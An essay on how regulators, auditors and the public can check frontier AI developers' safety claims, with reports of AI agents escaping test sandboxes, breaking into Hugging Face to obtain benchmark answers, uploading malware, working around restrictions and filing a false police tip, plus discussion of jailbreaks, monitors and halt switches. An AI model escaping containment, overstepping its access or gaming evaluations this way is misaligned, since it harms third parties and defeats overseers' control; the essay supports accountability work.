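# Who should review AI developers' safety claims: regulators, independent auditors or the public

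## What AI developers claim about safety, and what it means to check a claim

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When such a company releases a model, it usually publishes an account of the model's dangers. The account covers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, how often it misbehaves, and what the company has done about these problems. The company's own staff write the account, mostly from tests they ran themselves. Customers, insurers, governments and the public have to decide how far to believe it, with little other information.

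Many people therefore want someone outside the company to check its safety claims. The main candidates are government regulators, independent auditors and the public. Choosing among them requires knowing what kinds of claims developers make, because a reviewer well placed to test one kind can be useless for another.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers publish a system card with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. It opens with the catastrophic risks that Anthropic tracks under its policy, such as help with biological weapons. Later chapters cover skill at cyberattacks, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model works as an agent with tools, alignment (whether the model does what its developers and users intend), the model's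 welfare, and general ability. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the November card for the next pair of models, and its chapters come in much the same order.

Anthropic's September card includes some unflattering information. The company rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior as "low", up from "very low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. It disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic also notes that it ran most of the evaluations in-house.

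A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 28, 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union. The harms it covers include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sorts the risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. So far it has set tiers of risk for every category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

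Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests which tier it may have reached and weighs the risk that remains after safeguards. Its central rule is that it does not deploy the model if that risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards bring the risk down. The company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and describes this decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider could confirm that OpenAI's staff made such a judgment, but it would be much harder to show that they made it wrongly.

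OpenAI's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* also commits the company to having sufficient safeguards in place, even during development, once a model reaches a level called Critical. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. A conditional promise like this can be checked only once its condition is met, which has now happened for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, rates both of the company's new models Critical in that area, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A reviewer could now check whether OpenAI had the required safeguards in time, but would first have to establish which rules applied, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according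 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Six kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a true-or-false statement by a developer about a model's dangers, its safeguards or the company's own conduct. "We take safety seriously" hardly qualifies. Safety claims fall into six kinds.

*Capability* claims are about what a model cannot do. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judges that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", the point at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It is hard to show by testing that a model lacks an ability, because it may fail only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time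 test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that it was unclear what higher score would have put it there. Unless the developer sets that score in advance, an outsider could reproduce every number in the card and still be unable to say whether the conclusion follows.

*Safeguard strength* refers to how few attacks succeed. The usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt or trick that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic writes of Fable 5.1, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak." This describes the outcome of a search, so its value as evidence depends on who searched, how long they had and how skilled they were. A developer could make a firmer claim by giving a success rate, for instance that four of 5,000 attempts by professional testers got through.

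An *identity* claim is that the model the developer tested is the model its customers use. "The model" can mean several things. Anthropic takes snapshots at various points in training, and some versions have no safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the same is true of their successors. In the September card, the company states that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Even if that is correct, customers have to trust that Anthropic's servers are currently running that snapshot with the safeguards described.

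Claims about *internal process and control* concern the company more than the model. They cover who approves a release, what the staff monitor, and how fast they can intervene. OpenAI states in its Preparedness Framework that a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, that the leadership accepts or rejects them, and that a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure includes only the cases the monitors caught, so interpreting it requires a further claim about process, that the monitors catch most such cases.

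*Security of the weights* needs a separate category because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI states that it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as approval by several people and detailed logs. Readers can't tell from this list how well the measures work, but publishing much more detail could help a thief.

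The last kind of claim is *completeness*, meaning that the developer has left out nothing relevant. Developers seldom put this in writing, but many readers probably assume something like "this card reports every test result that bears on catastrophic risk". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets anyone tell whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". Anthropic's disclosure of the sandbox incident is some evidence of candor, but it cannot rule out a second, undisclosed incident. The other kinds of claim depend on completeness. If a company ran a biological weapons test five times and published only the lowest score, the published figure would be accurate, but the capability claim could still be false.

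### A claim that readers cannot test

In November 2026 OpenAI made an unusually precise process claim. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's research models run. OpenAI says the system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", and that output also stops if Control Room goes down. The company repeated the figure on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains more of the mechanism in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a particular program. The delay comes from a cache in the step that checks whether a job still has permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

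This is a good safety claim because it gives a number, a starting point and an end point. But a reader cannot test it. Control Room governs research jobs on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so nobody outside the company can start a job, order a halt and time the result, and they cannot learn about it by using ChatGPT. A reader also cannot tell from the figure alone whether 35 seconds is the slowest result from hundreds of drills or a number engineers calculated from the design.

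The claimed 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order to stop, so the switch does not shorten any delay before that decision. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the company's own report, as relayed by 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job.

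### Verification, evaluation and audit

Writers on this subject use "testing", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter when someone has to vouch for a result. Verification means establishing whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring a property of a model, system or organization, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based review of whether a company's claims are accurate or whether it meets a standard.

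Giving a model 200 questions about dangerous viruses and counting the right answers is evaluation. Confirming that the model got the score its developer published is verification. An auditor might do both, and would also ask whether the company followed its own framework when interpreting the score. Brundage and colleagues define audits of frontier developers similarly, as third parties verifying claims and evaluating against standards, with the condition that they have "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, a professor who tests a public chatbot, however skillfully, is evaluating it but not auditing it. Audits also vary in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence each one justifies.

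Checking the developer's own work also differs from testing the model afresh. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, calls checks on the developer's work confirmatory and describes three ways to do them. Suppose a company reports that its model scores just below the danger threshold on a test of autonomous AI research. A reviewer can rerun the test with the same prompts and scoring, which may expose mistakes in how the company ran it. This requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, both often hard to get, and the results will not match exactly because models vary from run to run. A second option is to examine the test's design and ask whether the tasks measure research ability at all, but this will miss a bug in the scoring code. A third is to follow the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release, looking for weak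 inferences. This relies on documents that describe how a safeguard should work, and the safeguard may work differently under stress.

In fresh testing, which the Forum classifies under "robustness", assessors choose their own methods. They may write new tasks or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. They can find dangers that the developer never thought to look for and that a confirmatory check, confined to the developer's tests, would probably miss. But a different result on a different test does not show that the published figure was wrong. Both methods also apply to claims about the company. A confirmatory reviewer of the 35-second claim would go through OpenAI's records of past halts, while a reviewer doing fresh testing would order halts at times of their own choosing and measure how long each took.

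Developers also bring in outsiders for specialist knowledge or extra labor. The Forum treats this as a separate function and acknowledges that it is less about evaluating safety claims. An outside organization's name in a system card therefore does not, by itself, show that anyone checked the company's conclusions.

How much a reviewer can check depends on access, which comes in three degrees. Black-box access lets a reviewer send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers all of the internals, including the weights. But many safety claims are about a company, and even white-box access to its models isn't enough to check those. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a developer allocates its computing power and makes its decisions,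 and to interview staff.

### The three candidate reviewers

Regulators are public bodies with legal power over developers. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already impose duties on them, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet those duties. Some government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models without regulating developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate sections on the institute's findings.

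Independent auditors are private organizations, for-profit or non-profit, that examine a developer from outside and report what they find. Few if any do this yet on the scale that Brundage and colleagues have in mind. Some research groups do parts of the work. For example, METR tested Mythos 5.1, and Apollo Research contributed to the GPT-6 Astra card.

The public means everyone else who works from published documents and publicly available products, including academics, journalists, customers and rival companies. Examples of their work include Mowshowitz's reviews of system cards and the Fortune article in which AI safety experts compared OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 with the framework on the company's website.

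People can support more than one kind of reviewer, and some developers favor outside review. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements and announced its support for two California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Supporters of different reviewers disagree about how much a reviewer has to see, and whether a company can safely show it to a government, a private firm or the public; how to interpret the record of outside reviews done so far; and who should choose the reviewer and who should pay.

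## Is a developer's own published report enough?

Instead of requiring outside review, a legislature could make frontier developers publish their safety claims, fine them for false ones, and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. California already does something close to this, and New York will from January 2027.

### The case for self-reporting

The people who trained a model know more about it than an outside reviewer could learn in a few weeks. They have watched it through training and thousands of test runs, they can examine its internals, and they know which results surprised them. They can share some of that knowledge in a published report without giving outsiders access to the model's weights.

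Publication also lets other people hold the company to what it wrote. Once a safety framework is public, critics can compare it with what the company does, as AI safety experts did with OpenAI's in July. Readers can also compare rival reports and see, for example, when four developers give results for biological weapons tests and a fifth gives none.

A penalty for false statements gives a developer more reason to report accurately, even on claims that no outsider has checked, because the company cannot know which of them an employee, a leaked file or a later accident will contradict. Self-reporting also costs the state very little, since it does not have to find and pay inspectors who understand frontier models. The duty to report can cover every developer from the day the law takes effect.

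When California's legislators passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, they wrote in their findings that "greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but they thought some companies reported too little or too inconsistently, so the law should make reporting mandatory and standardized.

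### What California and New York require

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of third parties to assess risks, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as this report. The report must summarize the company's assessments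 of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how much any third-party evaluators were involved. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers must separately report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public will not see these reports, because the state's public records law does not apply to them. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

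The law bans only some false statements about safety. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. Catastrophic risk means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false claim about how often a model gives bad medical advice would probably fall outside the ban. The ban also exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Violations carry a fine of up to $1 million, depending on their severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that breaks the ban faces no fine under this law.

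New York's RAISE Act copies most of this wording. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten matters. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, and it makes large developers pay for the state office that administers it.

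Both laws began as stronger bills. In late changes to SB 53, California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed assessments of internal use from what companies must publish, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

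As a result, neither law requires anyone outside the company to check what it publishes, though Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement. A developer must state how far third-party evaluators took part, but under the text it could report that none did.

That leaves the threat of a fine to deter false statements. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can incur it. A public finding of dishonesty would probably hurt more, but the attorney general first has to learn that a statement was false. California protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation, and it bars contracts that would stop them from doing so. These protections do not extend to contractors, and New York has no such provision.

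Fining a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. The laws allow this because they list the topics a framework must cover but set no minimum standard for most of them. OpenAI's framework, for example, makes deployment depend on "a holistic judgment" about risk, and a court would find it very hard to tell whether the company had broken that rule.

### Comparing the documents

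The argument from comparison depends on readers being able to find the same information in each report. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to compare the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards (short descriptions that accompany a model) from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They counted 947 different section titles. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

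They then built a 100-point scorecard, with 25 points for safety evaluations and 20 for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. For each item, a program searched the web for anything the developer had published. Three language models classified the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority classification was used. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, which supports the claim that comparison can be cheap.

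xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most other providers fell below 60%. The largest gap was in reporting on deception, meaning whether a model misleads people. The item was worth 4 points per model, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on it, and they lost 148. They lost 124 on hallucinations (confident false answers) and 116 on child safety, each also worth 4 points per model.

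These scores measure how complete the documents are, so a developer would score just as well if every figure in its system card were wrong. A specific description of a weak jailbreak test could also score as high as one of a strong test. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the team used as a reference point, has the same limit, though its method differs. For the May 2024 edition, Stanford used information that developers supplied directly. Mamirov and colleagues grant that this gives more depth, but it depends on the companies' cooperation, so they used only what anyone can find online. Either kind of score can embarrass a company into publishing more, but it doesn't show whether what the company publishes is true.

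### Accurate numbers that mislead

A developer can also mislead without stating anything false. The clearest examples come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a standard test) of 500 programming tasks that developers long used to advertise new models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a May 2026 essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the benchmark's flaws, describes how developers ran the test.

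Anthropic changed its method with nearly every release. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4 it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to five trials at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI changed its method less, but from o3-mini onward it used a subset of 477 tasks. Google appears to have run the full set for Gemini 3 and averaged ten trials. In the results table in the Opus 4.6 system card, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 can be fairly compared with each other.

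The choice of tasks alone can change a model's score by as much as the gains that companies announce as progress. Suppose a model solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23. It scores 84% on the subset but would score 80% on the full set of 500.

The essay does not accuse anyone of cheating. The weeks before a launch are chaotic, and if three of ten planned trials fail for technical reasons, the company may report five. Some of the changes were also public, which is how the writer could list them. But OpenAI often left out the number of trials or how it ran a test, and most people never read the method sections anyway.

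A company is tempted to make its model's programming scores high because they help sell it, but would usually prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. It could keep the model below a threshold without falsifying a figure by taking away a tool or switching off reasoning. A reader would need to know what the model scored under any other settings the company tried.

Companies leave out results for good reasons too. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in which the company explains why it did not give full results for one set of tests. The tests put the model in extreme scenarios to see whether it would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was probably in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect how it would really behave. That seems a sound reason, and the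 company was open about it. But only Anthropic had seen the results, and it decided which ones to publish about its own product.

### The Hugging Face breach

Two sets of incidents in 2026 were a harder test of the premise that developers know most. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) revealed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself, reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events, and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download). On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to "an AI agent framework".

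On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, so neither suggestion was right. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to get them. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

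Self-reporting worked well here in some respects. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company linked the breach to its models on July 20, so it told the public within about a day. An outsider probably could not have named the prototype, since nobody outside the company had access to it. On July 28, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

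The models broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. It had also missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's July 21 announcement, which described the test environment as "highly isolated", mentioned none of this.

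If OpenAI had kept quiet, people would still have known about the attack. The forensic specialists and police Hugging Face called in might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, and OpenAI must have realized this. Its prompt disclosure is therefore only modest evidence that a developer will report on itself when it could avoid doing so. Outsiders would almost certainly have missed the history inside OpenAI, which matters more for judging whether the company's containment works.

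### Incidents that no one had noticed

Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence of candor. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar escapes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had detected anything.

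Some evidence did exist outside the company. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defenses removed it. Anyone looking at PyPI's records could have seen the malware upload but would have had no obvious way to connect it with a safety test at Anthropic.

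The case also supports the argument that publication puts pressure on rivals. Anthropic credits OpenAI's announcement with prompting its search, and Axios reports that Meta made a similar disclosure in the following weeks. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months. The company found all three within two days of starting to look.

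On September 9, Anthropic corrected its account, reporting a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its July search had missed. Staff found the overlooked transcripts while assembling files for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. On closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away clear evidence that the systems were real. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements as evidence of their beliefs. It also acknowledged that its testing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe, so anyone relying on the system cards would have missed it too, even without Anthropic hiding anything.

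The July explanation was wrong, but Anthropic had published it quickly and labeled it as its current understanding. The good-faith exception in SB 53 is presumably meant for statements like this. Without it, a cautious company would wait until its lawyers were sure, and the affected organizations would hear later. But the exception also means that early reports can be wrong in the company's favor without legal penalty. In this case Anthropic corrected the error itself, though the work for an outside investigator helped bring about the correction.

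After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further unwanted behavior on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. The two statements are consistent, because Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. But Anthropic itself decided what counted as severe, and a reader of the first statement could easily have thought the list of incidents was complete.

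More detail about one of the October cases became public because the other party, the Philadelphia police, spoke about it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event. Those 81 days include the time the company took to discover it.

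The police then found the tip in their own records. The website had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. They had held the evidence since July but had no reason to look at it, and even a detective who read the tip would have seen only a false lead from an unknown person. Anthropic's report named none of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. That may well be right, but it meant other readers could not ask the victims whether "minimal real-world impact" was a fair description. They could ask the Philadelphia police, who objected publicly. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that the company had not informed them for months.

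### Would the law have required these disclosures?

The Record noted in July that the Hugging Face breach had raised questions about what a company must disclose when its AI system causes unintended harm. SB 53 was already in force, and its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm on the catastrophic scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. None of the incidents came close to meeting these three. The fourth requires a developer to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either that OpenAI's models met this description when they broke out of their test environment, or that they only exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody. The false tip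 in Philadelphia clearly did not qualify.

Even a report under SB 53 would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public would have learned of it through an anonymous annual summary. Outsiders therefore depended mostly on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish for the facts about these incidents. Publishing exposed OpenAI to legal scrutiny. In August the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed the company about the breach, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. Supporters of disclosure hope for this kind of accountability, but it may make the next company that finds something similar in its logs less willing to publish.

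The deadlines also depend on what the company knows. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it has enough facts to believe that one occurred. Both states require a company's framework to cover how it identifies incidents, but let the company decide how hard to search. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in January 2026. If it had been reportable in California, the 15 days would not have started until August, when somebody came across the transcripts.

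## The case for review by the public

California and New York require large developers to publish safety claims but assign nobody to check them, so checking is left to whoever takes an interest. That includes academic researchers, journalists, civil society groups, organizations that run benchmarks independently of the developers, and ordinary users. It also includes employees who speak out without their company's permission, although they have seen things the others cannot.

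### The advantages of working without a contract

An auditor hired by a developer has to agree with it on what to examine and, usually, on what to publish. A newspaper or university lab has no such agreement, so if its findings embarrass the developer, the developer can dispute them but can't end the review or keep the report private.

There are also many outsiders. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) estimated that general-purpose AI systems had reached about a billion people, and expressed doubt that the companies' testing teams had a fluent speaker of every language those people use. Any user can notice a flaw, and some are doctors or lawyers who would recognize a bad answer that an engineer would miss.

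The public also looks at harms that a commissioned review may leave out. A review built around a safety framework or SB 53 will concentrate on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. It probably won't cover whether a chatbot helps a 13-year-old hide an eating disorder, even though developers make safety claims to parents about that kind of conversation.

Outsiders can also run the same tests on competing chatbots. Developers' system cards don't allow this comparison when each describes its own tests. In November and December 2025, the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten popular chatbots for help with violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they used 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. Eight of the ten chatbots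 were willing to help, and only Anthropic's Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, which puts the number of responses at more than 700.

### How outsiders check a claim

The most direct method is to use the product as a customer would. The tester first turns the developer's promise into something observable. If a company promises to warn parents of danger, a message about suicide from an account linked to a parent should produce an alert. The tester registers accounts and writes prompts for both single exchanges and longer conversations, because a safeguard that works on the first message may fail on the twentieth. Reviewers then grade the replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, works roughly this way. Its *How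 we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its prompts imitate young people's questions and that it also uses industry benchmarks.

Independent benchmark runners repeat tests for which developers have published scores. A model that solves 400 of 500 tasks once may solve 395 or 405 the next time, so a one-point gap from the published score may be chance. A ten-point gap suggests that the developer used different settings or made a mistake. When the developer hasn't published its settings, the runner can still test every company's model in the same way, which makes the scores comparable even if they differ from the published ones.

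Comparing versions of a developer's safety framework costs even less. A watchdog saves each version and looks for promises that have disappeared or become vaguer. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, tracks such changes and apparent violations on a dashboard called Watchtower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's framework for its detail but urges the company to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0.

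Some groups turn this reading into scores. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, and Anthropic led in five of six domains, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) measured 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Yet Anthropic scored about 80% when Mamirov and colleagues measured how complete its documentation was. How careful a company looks therefore depends on the criteria, and none of these scores shows whether its claims are true. Scorecards are more useful for finding promises that are missing or too vague to check.

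The last method is to collect reports of incidents. A hundred similar complaints from unconnected users may reveal a flaw that nobody tested for, though a single complaint proves little. Somebody has to gather the complaints, remove duplicates and try to reproduce the problem. Developers may not be doing this well through their own complaint channels. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes an exercise in which the company left nearly every report of harmful content unanswered.

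### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The company promised "stronger built-in safety protections", including more alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could rerun the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all and published the results on October 7 in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

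Some of the protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But other results got worse. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that when the institute's clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% after it. The share of replies that pointed the teenager to a specific health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

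Testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for an hour, but no parent got an alert. The institute received four alerts in total, all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that the system can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. That delay could explain the failures on newly linked accounts, though Fowler says the testers also saw failures well after it should have ended. The testers could tell that no alert had come, which is what a parent most needs to know, but they had to guess why.

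OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from behavior and move teenagers who registered as adults into the teen version of its chatbot. Over a week, testers used adult accounts to send about 1,000 prompts about things like puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote outright that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the stated age in its replies, but OpenAI's system never switched the accounts to the teen version.

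These results have some weaknesses. A before-and-after test cannot separate the effect of the teen version from any other change that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in the same weeks. Adults also played the part of the teenagers, and Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior*, using online feeds as an example, that data donated by real people reflect actual use better than simulated users do. Reviewers can also have a conflict of interest even without a contract. The institute takes some of its money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, although it says it has full editorial independence.

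A second group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also found that OpenAI almost never notified parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Its testers posed as children, and the center judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, rising to 82% when the testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. The 41% depends heavily on which prompts the group chose, so it is not an estimate of how often a real child gets a harmful answer. The center is also helping Oregon in a lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is not neutral. But two groups with different funders and different prompts found the same failure to alert parents, and anyone can check the result by linking two accounts and trying it.

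### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

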